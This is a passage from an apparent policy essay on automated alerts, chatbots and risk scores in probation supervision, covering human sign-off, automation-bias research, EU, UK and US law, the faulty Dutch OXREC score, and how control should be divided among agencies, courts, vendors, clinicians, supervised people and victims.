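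Reversibility is also easy to misjudge. An action should count as reversible only if cancelling it would put the person back where he was. If a man loses his night job because of a curfew, he won't get the job back just because a court lifts the curfew a week later.

The usual argument for letting software act alone is urgency. That argument is good for a message, which arrives in seconds, but much weaker for an arrest, because police need time to reach the person anyway and a five-minute review may add little to the delay. If a case is urgent only because the agency has nobody at work overnight, the agency should pay for a night reviewer before it lets software request arrests.

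The fourth criterion resembles the line that Adler, Antoine and Varshney, in *A Line in the Sand*, want courts and agencies to draw. They call for a moratorium on any criminal justice AI that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. They would still let software help case managers find services and housing, with humans deciding sensitive matters. This line works for clear cases, but an intervention can move from one side of it to the other. A crisis chat helps a man until his officer learns from it that he has been drinking, and an offer of treatment becomes a threat if refusing it goes on his record. It is safer to ask what happens if he ignores a message and who else will learn about it.

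Severity and reversibility should therefore decide whether a human approves first, and urgency should decide how quickly that human must be available. The cost rule described earlier separately determines how certain a prediction must be before the system acts on it. Even when a prediction is 95% certain, a person should have to answer for an arrest.

### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

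The best experiment in criminal justice, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit.

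Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. When judges didn't see the tool's recommendation, their decisions still matched it in about 70% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement to about 75%, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges on missed court dates and new violent crimes. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble without bail.

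The judges were less harsh than the tool advised, but its advice didn't improve their decisions. The trial's design may partly explain this null result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a trial's design can change how judges respond to the advice. For example, a judge who sees scores in half of her cases might start to apply the same logic to the other half, which would hide an effect.

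Other evidence on judges is similar. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found that risk tools had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often overrode the tools, and the review found no sign of over-reliance. A Virginia study by Stevenson and Doleac, summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that higher scores led to longer sentences. But judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. That leniency may not have been a mistake, because many judges think youth reduces blame even though it raises the risk of reoffending.

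Reviewers who override a tool don't always improve on it, because they may rely on the wrong parts of the extra information they have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, only some of whom did better than the algorithm. An earlier working paper of that study put the share at about one in ten. The better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which was a poor indicator of risk.

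Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested for it in 1,592 members of the public and a group of cadets at the US military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But the experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they fail to act when no warning appears. That failure matters a great deal in monitoring, because an officer who trusts the dashboard may not phone a man whose tag shows nothing unusual.

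The effort needed to correct an AI also affects how well people check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and when they already thought well of AI. An officer faces much the same situation when accepting an alert takes one click but dismissing it requires writing a paragraph.

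Professionals may resist automation bias better than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't, and it was weak or absent when experts did realistic versions of their own work. But Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a study of live face recognition in London, where police judged the software's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

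Most of the criminal justice evidence on human sign-off comes from studies of judges, who consider one case at a time and hear from lawyers. A probation officer clearing a queue of alerts has neither advantage, so the results for judges probably overstate how well sign-off works in probation. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with officers.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. His first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They trust wrong outputs and override right ones, even after training.

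His second objection is that the rules do harm by making a bad tool look safe enough to buy. An agency can praise its software for being more accurate than its staff and then, when somebody complains, cite the staff as the safeguard. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on whoever was operating the software. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, the vendors and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had put it into use.

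Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score that can't change any sentence is useless, and if it can change sentences, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the errors that worried the court.

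The newer evidence weakens Green's first objection. Judges do not seem to defer to risk scores, and in Dane County, replacing judges with the tool would have made decisions worse. Some of the experiments that show automation bias used online workers who had no stake in the answers. But Angelova's findings support Green's claim that most overrides don't help.

Another reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that due process often entitles people to review by an impartial decision-maker, and that a human can step in when the data are wrong or the case is unusual. This is a good argument for sign-off on an arrest, where the person may have an explanation that no sensor could record. But the same paper found that simple decision trees with a few cues could accurately model judges' bail decisions, so judges may give each case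 less individual attention than the argument assumes.

Neither reply answers the second objection. If a reviewer catches half of a tool's errors, the agency that chose the tool is still responsible for the rest. Green would keep humans involved, but he wants agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. An agency could start by asking whether it would still buy the software if reviewers caught only the errors they catch in tests.

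### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs enough time. Approving an arrest request should normally include an attempt to phone the person. If the agency doesn't have enough staff for that, it has to raise the threshold so that the system proposes fewer arrests.

The person signing off also needs to see more than a score. *AI in Corrections*, by Rowland, Shah and Chandra, describes a pilot in the US federal courts in which software searched the notes on 133,000 supervision cases for signs of ties to violent extremists. Officers who knew the cases saw the exact data behind each classification and explained what the software had got wrong, and the team then revised it. The paper reports that accuracy improved with each round but gives no error rate.

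For a GPS alert, the equivalent data would be the full location track, the signal quality, the exact wording of the condition and the person's own account. These are probably more useful than an explanation of how the model works. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong.

The reviewer must also have the authority to disagree and must not be penalized for using it. An officer who dismisses a real alert may face an inquiry, while one who approves a false alert may never hear about it again. Some agencies add to the incentive to approve by requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval only for overrides. Green thinks such rules deserve testing, but the labelling experiment suggests that they would lead reviewers to correct fewer errors. It would be fairer to require a one-sentence reason for every decision.

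An agency can check whether review works by adding invented cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The rate of agreement can't show this, because an officer who approves 98% of requests may not be reading them, or the software may be very good.

### When an alert is already a decision

Agencies often reply that an alert only informs the officer, who then decides. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar defence used by the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which told her that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

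The case concerned Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules wouldn't cover SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

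As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and the court relied on the German court's account of how banks behave. The same alert could therefore be a decision in one probation office and not in another. If officers in one office investigate every forbidden-zone alert and dismiss half of them, those alerts are probably just information. If another office requests a warrant after 95 of every 100 strap alerts without phoning anyone, the alert is in effect the decision by the court's reasoning. The official who set the alert threshold has also decided many cases at once. Jenkins warns that such settings may get little review after installation.

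Under this test, an alert may count as a decision because officers follow it nearly every time, even if they do so because it is nearly always right. It would be foolish to make them disagree more often just to keep the alert outside the law's scope. The agency should instead treat the alert as a decision and give the person the safeguards that go with one.

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, applies when probation services process data to carry out criminal sentences. Its wording is close enough to the GDPR's that the court might well reason as it did in SCHUFA, but that ruling did not settle the point.

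### Hearings and federal rules in the United States

Most of the law protects people from adverse decisions, and much less of it covers messages meant to help them:

| Law | Adverse decisions it reaches | Does it reach supportive messages? |
|---|---|---|
| *Morrissey* and *Gagnon* | Revocation of parole or probation | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact uses of AI by federal executive agencies | Only if they significantly affect rights, health or safety |
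| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Rarely |
| EU AI Act | Mainly risk models and emotion recognition | Yes, through its rules on manipulation and chatbots |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant adverse decisions without meaningful human involvement | Rarely |
| Council of Europe recommendation | Any that affect human rights, though it isn't binding | Yes |

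In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't revoke parole without a fair process. Soon after a parolee is arrested, someone not directly involved in the case, who may be another parole officer, must decide whether there is probable cause to believe that he broke a condition of his parole. A fuller hearing follows before a neutral body such as a parole board. The parolee must get written notice of the alleged violation, see the evidence, and be allowed to speak and call witnesses. He can also question the witnesses against him unless the hearing officer finds good cause to refuse. If the board revokes his parole, it must give written reasons. *Gagnon v. Scarpelli* (1973) extended these rights to probation. It also held that the state should normally provide a lawyer to someone who asks for one and has a plausible claim that he didn't commit the violation.

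A man who disputes a GPS reading fits that description well. His lawyer can ask for the location track and question whoever interpreted it, but can't cross-examine the system that produced it. These rights mostly begin after his arrest, and the *Morrissey* court thought a two-month wait for the final hearing would not be unreasonable. He could lose his job over a false alert long before he wins. If he waives the hearing, perhaps to get home sooner, the alert may never be tested.

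*Morrissey* doesn't cover a tighter curfew, but other rules may. In the federal system, a court must normally hold a hearing before it makes probation conditions stricter, unless the person waives it. Software that tightened a curfew by itself would bypass that hearing.

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, applies earlier in the process. It treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, with or without human oversight. Agencies therefore can't use human oversight as the excuse that Green criticizes. They must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

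A crisis chatbot could well count as high-impact because it affects safety, while an appointment reminder would not. But the memorandum binds only federal executive agencies, one of which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC. Federal probation officers elsewhere work for the courts, and state and local agencies supervise the great majority of Americans on probation and parole, so the memorandum covers the supervision of very few people.

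### The European Union

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect him. A state can make exceptions by law, but it must at least give the person a right to human intervention. The prohibition would clearly cover an automatic recall to prison or an automatically tightened curfew, but not a reminder. It would cover a crisis conversation only if the conversation significantly affected him, for example by bringing police to his door.

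The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems by their use. It generally treats those that assess someone's risk of reoffending as high-risk, and it bans predicting crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A plain geofence alert probably falls outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that humans can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It doesn't choose among the four arrangements, and the degree of oversight it requires depends on the risk. It mentions automation bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that providers only have to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak remedy if, as Green reports, the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the machine.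 Article 26 is more practical, because it requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing reoffending risk and recognising emotions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025.

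One of those bans covers software that infers emotions from biometric data at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't cover probation. A wristband that inferred anger from a supervised man's pulse would be lawful but classed as high-risk, while the same wristband on his officer would usually be illegal. A chatbot that infers anger only from the words he types falls outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition, because they aren't biometric data.

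The ban on manipulation does apply to supportive messages. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The late-night messages in the earlier invented example might qualify if people lost their jobs because of them. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so it could apply even if the software found the tactic by itself and nobody used it "purposefully". The ban does not affect ordinary reminders. The Act also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious.

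### Britain and the Council of Europe

British law used to prohibit law enforcement agencies from making significant decisions by machine alone unless another law authorised this. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows such decisions with safeguards, under rules that took effect in February 2026. The agency must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. But it can use sensitive data, such as health data from a wristband, for such a decision only with explicit consent or legal authority.

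These rules cover decisions that have an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect, and that no human was meaningfully involved in making. They therefore usually do not cover supportive messages. To judge whether the involvement was meaningful, the agency must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. An officer who approves every request without reading it would probably not count as meaningfully involved, though the Act sets no minimum time or evidence for a review.

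The agency can also skip the safeguards when it needs to, for instance to protect public security, provided that a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Of the four arrangements, Parliament has moved from something close to approval first towards review afterwards. Review afterwards is reasonable for an urgent warning to a victim but a poor fit for an arrest, because the man may already be in a cell when a human looks at his case.

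The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) is the only one of these texts written specifically for prisons and probation. It allows automatic alerts about non-compliance if they improve monitoring and decisions, but leaves final responsibility with professionals. Decisions that follow from a risk assessment "should not be automated", which would rule out automatically tightening a curfew whenever a person's risk score rises. If a decision affects someone's human rights, that person should have access to human review and an effective way to complain.

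The recommendation also deals directly with help, unlike most of the other texts. Agencies may use AI to personalise treatment plans and manage appointments, but not to replace face-to-face contact with staff. An agency that cancelled a man's meetings because he had a crisis chatbot would go against this, even if every chatbot conversation went well. The recommendation isn't binding, so he couldn't sue based on it alone.

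## Who should control the system

An officer who approves an arrest request relies on decisions that other people made months earlier. Those people decided that the agency needed the software, set the threshold for alerts, and wrote the message that the person under supervision received before the officer saw the case. They may have more influence over what happens to that person than the officer does, and an outsider may struggle to find out who they are.

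### Seven powers

Control over an automated intervention consists of at least seven powers, and different bodies can hold them:

| Power | A decision it covers | Suggested holder |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Whether the system exists to protect a victim, support sobriety or catch violations | Elected officials, in public; the court, for each person's conditions |
| Choosing triggers and thresholds | How near is too near, and how many false alerts to accept | The agency, within limits that the court sets |
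| Writing or approving messages | Whether a message offers help or gives an order | A treatment service for help; the agency for orders |
| Seeing the data | Whether an officer reads the whole chat or gets only an alert | Staff who need it for a stated task, and the person himself |
| Stopping the system | Ending one chat tonight, or switching off a feature for everyone | The worker on duty for one case; the agency or an inspectorate for everyone |
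| Hearing complaints | Whether an alert was false and who must correct the record | Someone who doesn't report to the officer's manager |
| Auditing results | How many alerts were correct, and for whom | An independent inspectorate |

In England and Wales, control is already divided between the courts, two tagging contractors and the officials who decide on enforcement. This division grew out of contracts, and nobody designed it as a set of checks. A wearer with a faulty tag may struggle to work out whom to ring.

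Most of the seven powers matter before or after an incident. During an incident, one worker has to be in charge, because a committee would be too slow to respond to, for example, a man walking towards his former partner's flat. So it makes sense to divide control only over the planning and the review.

### The Dutch risk score that was never right

The Dutch probation service adopted a risk score called OXREC in 2018. From 13 facts, such as age, sex and drug use, OXREC estimates the chance that someone will reoffend within two years and labels it low, medium or high. It doesn't message anyone or act on its own, but its failure is unusually well documented because inspectors read the code. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), officers had to complete OXREC for everyone they advised a court or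 prosecutor about, and they used it about 43,500 times a year.

OXREC has one formula for people in prison and another for everyone else. The probation service's software swapped them, so its estimates were too low for prisoners and too high for people outside prison. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. Officers had nowhere to record severe mental illness, which raises the estimate in the original formula, so the software treated everyone as free of it.

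The inspectors simulated OXREC's results with and without these faults. For reoffending in general, about 14% of the simulated cases got a risk category that was too low, and 7% got one that was too high. For violent reoffending, about 6% got the wrong category. Because these percentages come from a simulation and not a count of real files, multiplying them by 43,500 would not give the number of people affected.

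The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, according to the government's response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). According to the response, software faults caused the wrong categories. But the inspectors' figures also include the effect of leaving out facts such as mental illness, so correcting the swap solved only part of the problem.

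The inspectors had warned the heads of the probation organisations in July 2025, but OXREC stayed in use until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 more times in those seven months. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a set of written answers to the Dutch parliament, the state secretary defended the delay by saying that officers first needed new working arrangements and that nobody had thought OXREC could responsibly be paused earlier. Seven months is a long time to prepare for OXREC's replacement, the officers' own structured judgement with safeguards such as a check by a colleague.

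She also told parliament that nobody can now establish whether the faults changed officers' advice, because a human judgement can't be reconstructed afterwards. Officers' conclusions matched OXREC's in 78% of cases, but they might have reached many of the same conclusions without it. The software showed officers the score immediately before they entered their final judgement. If it had recorded their estimate before showing the score, auditors could now compare that estimate with the final judgement.

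A programmer could have caught the swap before launch by working through almost any example by hand, because the score was wrong in every case, if sometimes only slightly. Officers had less chance of noticing, because the software didn't show them the weights and a training podcast told them that their judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. Defence lawyers could have recalculated a client's score from the published formula, and the inspectors found 97 published court judgments that mention OXREC. But a lawyer who reads a percentage in an official report has little reason to suspect the arithmetic.

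The best opportunity to find the swap came in 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OXREC's neighbourhood score could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. He was worried about discrimination and hadn't found the swap himself, but anyone testing his claim would have had to run OXREC with and without the score, and might well have noticed that the results didn't match the published formula. Neither the probation service nor the minister had tested the claim when they responded to it. The service replied that OXREC has no question about ethnicity, and the minister told parliament that it takes social and economic status into account.

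Dividing control protects people only if each power is assigned to a named person or committee. The three organisations that provide probation in the Netherlands shared algorithms, but the inspectors found that no single person or committee was responsible for them. Nobody had the job of checking that the software worked as documented.

### The agency and the court

The supervision agency has the strongest claim to run the system from day to day. It is responsible for the people it supervises, its officers know them, and it can send someone to find them. The Dutch government justifies risk tools by the same responsibility. In another set of answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the state secretary said that protecting society is a core aim of probation and that risk assessment is an important way to achieve it, provided officials carry out the assessments responsibly.

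The agency shouldn't be the only judge of whether the system works. Its managers chose the software, defended it in public and planned their staffing around it, so admitting a serious fault is hard for them. The Dutch organisations showed no sign of wanting to hide anything, yet they took seven months to pause a score they knew was wrong.

A court is better placed to set the limits for each person. A judge can hear from the man being monitored, learn what his former partner needs, and doesn't have to justify spending on the software. The court's order could specify the forbidden area, the data the agency may collect, who gets a warning and when the monitoring ends. It shouldn't set the threshold for a stress detector, because a judge who sees one case at a time can't tell how many of the detector's alerts are false.

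Judges can also order unnecessary monitoring. Pandian cites an investigation by the American news organisation Injustice Watch, which found a judge ordering alcohol-monitoring bracelets for defendants whose charges had nothing to do with alcohol. In Britain, the experts published by the Government Office for Science say little is known about how judges interpret probation's risk assessments or consider technology when sentencing. Giving courts more control would therefore require training judges and telling them the results of the monitoring they order.

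### What vendors are paid for

Vendors know their sensors best, and often only their engineers can repair a failed server at 2 am. The same British experts want technology companies involved in policymaking, so that their products do what officials intend and work with other systems. This makes vendors worth consulting, but the way customers pay them is a good reason not to let them set the thresholds.

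Some American companies bill people for every day of monitoring and sue those who don't pay, according to Pandian. Suppose a company charges 1,000 people $5 a day each, and its data shows that 200 of them no longer need monitoring. Ending their monitoring would cost the company $365,000 a year. An agency that pays for monitoring at least gives its managers a financial reason to end it when it isn't useful, but if the wearer pays, neither the agency nor the vendor saves money by stopping.

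The vendor loses little from false alerts because officers spend the time clearing them. An agency could deduct money from the vendor's payment for each one, but the vendor could then protect its income by making the detector less sensitive. The agency would do better to pay a fixed fee, deduct for both false alerts and missed events, and have someone other than the vendor count them.

Trade secrecy makes a vendor's errors harder to find. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about a commercial risk score, the defendant objected that he couldn't examine how the score worked because the company that sold it, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it was enough that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score. It also required future pre-sentence reports to warn judges that the company had withheld its method.

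But checking the answers is of limited use without the weights. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole in New York after getting a high score from the same product, COMPAS. He found a wrong answer on his form but couldn't show how much it mattered, because he couldn't see the weights. The Dutch inspectors, by contrast, could spot the wrong weight for drug problems because researchers had published the right one.

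A vendor can also alter a system after the agency has approved it, as happened with the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa. One update to a central server can change the model, the threshold or the wording for every customer at once. An agency should insist on advance notice of changes, rerun a stored set of past cases on the new version, and keep the right to return to the old one. Adler and colleagues suggest a similar check for language models, in which evaluators pair questions from real casework with ideal answers, test the model on them before launch, and repeat the test to detect drift.

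Agencies also need to plan how a system can be stopped, because stopping it may harm people. In October 2010 a database at the American monitoring company BI filled up, and agencies lost tracking alerts for about 16,000 people for roughly 12 hours. Officials in Wisconsin held some of these people in jail until the service came back, although the fault was the company's. A contract should therefore let the agency switch off one feature, such as a chatbot, while leaving the location alerts running. The agency also needs a written plan for handling outages without jailing the people it monitors.

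It would also help if the contract barred the vendor from citing trade secrecy to withhold information from courts, defence lawyers or inspectors, who could agree to keep what they see confidential. The contract could also require the vendor to hand over all records in a usable form when it ends. Otherwise an agency might keep a bad system to avoid losing the evidence in those records.

### Ministers and technology companies

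Companies can influence a system long before anyone signs a contract. On 8 May 2025, British justice ministers held a roundtable with the technology industry, hosted by the trade association techUK. The Ministry of Justice's press release that day, *Tech companies urged to join drive to cut crime*, listed topics including tracking offenders more effectively, using data to improve risk assessments and helping people rehabilitate through digital platforms.

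The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025), a reply to Donald Campbell of the campaign group Foxglove, lists the attendees. Besides techUK, it names 29 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Palantir and the two main tagging contractors, Serco and Allied Universal. The charity Nacro also attended. Two ministers and 11 officials attended for the government, at least three of them from the ministry's commercial team. The list includes no victims' organisation, court or inspectorate.

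According to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *Measures proposed to enable a ‘tech-led approach to justice’* (2025), the companies' suggestions included tracking devices under offenders' skin, robots to contain them, driverless prison vehicles and quantum computers to predict behaviour. The companies had been asked to imagine the justice system of 2050. In GB News' *Microchip prisoners to track their movements 24/7, tech bosses tell minister*, a ministry source called the meeting a brainstorming exercise, not official policy. There is no sign that the ministry has bought any of these technologies.

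The Ministry of Justice's *MoJ Innovation Den 2025* (2025), a call for ideas that followed the roundtable, summarises what officials told the companies. A regional probation director said that practitioners spend 40% of their time on administration, a real problem that software might ease. But the ministry's chief scientific adviser, Hugh Stickland, wanted partnerships with industry, academia and startups that ran "from problem definition to evaluation". That would give sellers a part in setting the purpose and auditing the results, the two powers they should least have.

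The call invited companies to pitch ideas to ministers, including for a "prison outside of prison" that would combine wearables, location data and behavioural monitoring. The stated selection criteria were transformational impact, innovation and fit with the ministry's themes. They did not include evidence that an idea worked, though that may be too much to ask of early ideas. The ministry stressed that it wasn't committing to buy anything. Pandian reports that seven companies made pitches, including one for a smell monitor built from synthetic brain cells.

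In October 2024, seven months before the roundtable, experts convened by the Government Office for Science advised choosing the desired outcomes before considering technology, but all three themes in the ministry's call start with what technology could do. The order matters because an agency that starts with the outcome can still conclude that it needs more officers or hostel beds. Pandian goes further and wants campaigners to resist any expansion of monitoring, not negotiate over who controls it. A public decision about purpose also has to allow for rejecting that expansion.

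### Clinicians and inspectors

A treatment service has a good claim to approve supportive messages, because its staff know what tends to calm people and have professional duties towards the man that a probation agency doesn't. But they can't send police, and they may be reluctant to pass on a threat if it means losing a patient's trust. If the agency pays for their service, they may also find it hard to refuse its requests. They should therefore approve only the wording and the rules for handing over a chat. The agency should send any orders under its own name, because a man who gets a curfew warning from his therapist may stop talking to the therapist.

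An independent inspectorate is the natural auditor. The Dutch Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid took ten months to find faults in OXREC that the probation service had missed for seven years. But this was its first investigation of algorithms, and it had limited power to act on the findings. It thought it logical to suspend OXREC if the service couldn't fix the faults quickly, but left this out of its numbered recommendations, noting the service's warning about severe effects on its operations. An inspectorate would be a stronger check if it could order an agency to suspend a faulty feature, with a right of appeal to a court.

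HM Inspectorate of Probation, which covers England and Wales, is still learning how to inspect services shaped by data and generative AI. In its *Digital Transformation Strategy 2026-2028*, published in September 2026, it plans to build the knowledge it needs to do so. Probation already uses video check-ins with automated face matching, so software is being introduced before the inspectorate is fully prepared to inspect it.

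The United States has no national inspectorate for state and local probation. At the workshop behind Adler and colleagues' brief, participants discussed standards for AI in criminal justice and wanted a body with more enforcement power or influence than the federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards. They came from IBM, Microsoft, the Vera Institute, the Council on Criminal Justice and elsewhere, but the brief presents this as the group's idea, not as any organisation's policy. One participant, Sara Friedman of the Council of State Governments Justice Center, would rule out some uses altogether, arguing that the justice system deprives people of their liberty and "shouldn't be using AI to do this".

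### What the supervised person could decide

The person under supervision could reasonably control the decisions that concern only how to help him, and there are many of these, even though a court ordered the supervision because of what he did or may have done. He may know that he is at risk after two nights without sleep, that his brother can talk him down but his mother can't, and that the words "stay calm" make him angrier. An agency could ask him for these details in an ordinary appointment and put them into the software.

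Psychiatrists have tested a similar idea, the joint crisis plan, in which a patient and clinicians agree in advance on warning signs and how to respond to them. In an English trial of 160 people, published in 2004, 13% of those with a plan were later detained for treatment, compared with 27% of those without one. A larger trial, published in 2013, found almost no difference, perhaps because many clinicians didn't engage with the plans. So asking a man what helps him is probably useful only if the people and software that respond to him use his answers.

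The person under supervision should also be able to pause supportive messages without penalty, for instance for 24 hours. He should be able to see a log of every alert, including its cause, who read it and what they did. If he adds an explanation, someone should decide within a set time, such as two weeks, whether to correct the entry. Any correction has to reach every system that uses the entry, including any that calculates a risk score.

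People who have worn the devices can also help improve their design. According to Pandian, people fitted with alcohol bracelets told Injustice Watch that the vibrations from readings every 30 minutes kept them awake at night. An agency that had a few people test the bracelet for a week would have learnt this before using it more widely.

Public safety limits these choices when they would put someone else at risk. He can't redraw the exclusion zone, turn off the location alert that protects his former partner, or name her as his emergency contact. His log must leave out anything that reveals where she is. If he has threatened someone, he also can't veto an alert to the worker on duty.

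The easiest way to respect both his choices and her safety is to separate support from protection. He should be able to pause the messages, craving scores and wristband readings, which support him, but not the location alert, which protects her. Her warning should never depend on his pulse, because he can still be dangerous when calm, and a flat watch battery mustn't leave her without protection.

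### What victims can claim

A victim the system is meant to protect has a strong claim to a warning and to honest information about what will happen next. Nobody should let her believe police will come within minutes if an officer may not read the alert until morning. She should choose whether warnings come by text, by phone or through a friend, and the agency should tell her when the system is down. Victims of serious violent and sexual crimes in England and Wales can already ask for licence conditions such as exclusion zones. It would be a small step to consult them before an agency shrinks a zone or makes an alert less sensitive.

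These claims don't entitle her to read his chats or health data. She also shouldn't have the final say over the zone or the threshold, partly for her own sake. If her signature could remove the zone, a controlling former partner would have a reason to pressure her into signing. A court can take her wishes into account without making her responsible for the decision.

### Friday, 11 pm

At 11 pm on a Friday, a man's watch records a pulse far above his usual level, and his phone is 300 metres from his former partner's door. The exclusion zone starts at her street, so he hasn't broken a condition. Suppose past checks found that one in five such alerts involved a real crisis. With the invented costs used earlier, a 20% chance justifies messaging him and alerting a worker, but an arrest would require 80%.

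At walking pace he could reach her door in less than four minutes, so the software has to alert the worker when it messages him, without waiting for a reply. Whoever controls the system, this alert is necessary and a worker has to be on duty to receive it. Dividing control doesn't pay for night staff, so I assume that both arrangements already have a worker on duty.

| | Agency control | Divided control |
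|---|---|---|
| What may happen automatically | The software sends the agency's standard message and alerts the worker | The software alerts the worker and sends a message that a treatment service approved, offering to ring his brother |
| Who must be told | The worker; the former partner only if agency policy provides for it | The worker; the former partner too, if he enters the zone, as the court ordered |
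| Who may stop it | The worker can end the chat or cancel the alert | The worker can do the same; the man can end the chat but not the location alert |
| What people review on Monday | His officer reviews the alert, and the agency audits itself | His officer reviews the alert, he can challenge the entry, and inspectors later check a sample |

Under agency control, the worker rings him and decides whether to call the police. This may work well if the agency has good staff and sensible rules. It also means everyone involved answers to the same manager, which is an advantage. But the former partner's protection depends on the agency's policy, which managers can change without telling her or the court.

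Under divided control, the worker has the same authority that night and can send police without permission from the court, the vendor or a clinician, who have done their work beforehand. If he enters her street, the software warns her at once in the way she chose, whatever his watch shows. If he threatens her in the chat, the worker can warn her even though he is still outside the zone.

Suppose he answers the phone and says he ran for his bus after a late shift and missed it. The worker hears traffic, watches his location until he boards the next bus, and then closes the case. The former partner gets no warning, because he never entered the zone or threatened her.

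If the agency controls the system, his officer may accept the explanation on Monday but still leave an entry that reads "agitated near victim's address". A new officer could take that entry seriously six months later, and a risk model might count it. If control is divided, he sees the entry and sends in his shift record, and someone outside his officer's team corrects it. The inspectors can count the alert as false if it is in their sample.

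If a man under supervision keeps setting off alerts at the same bus stop, the agency will want to turn off alerts there. Before it does, it should ask his former partner, who may know that he used to wait for her at that stop.
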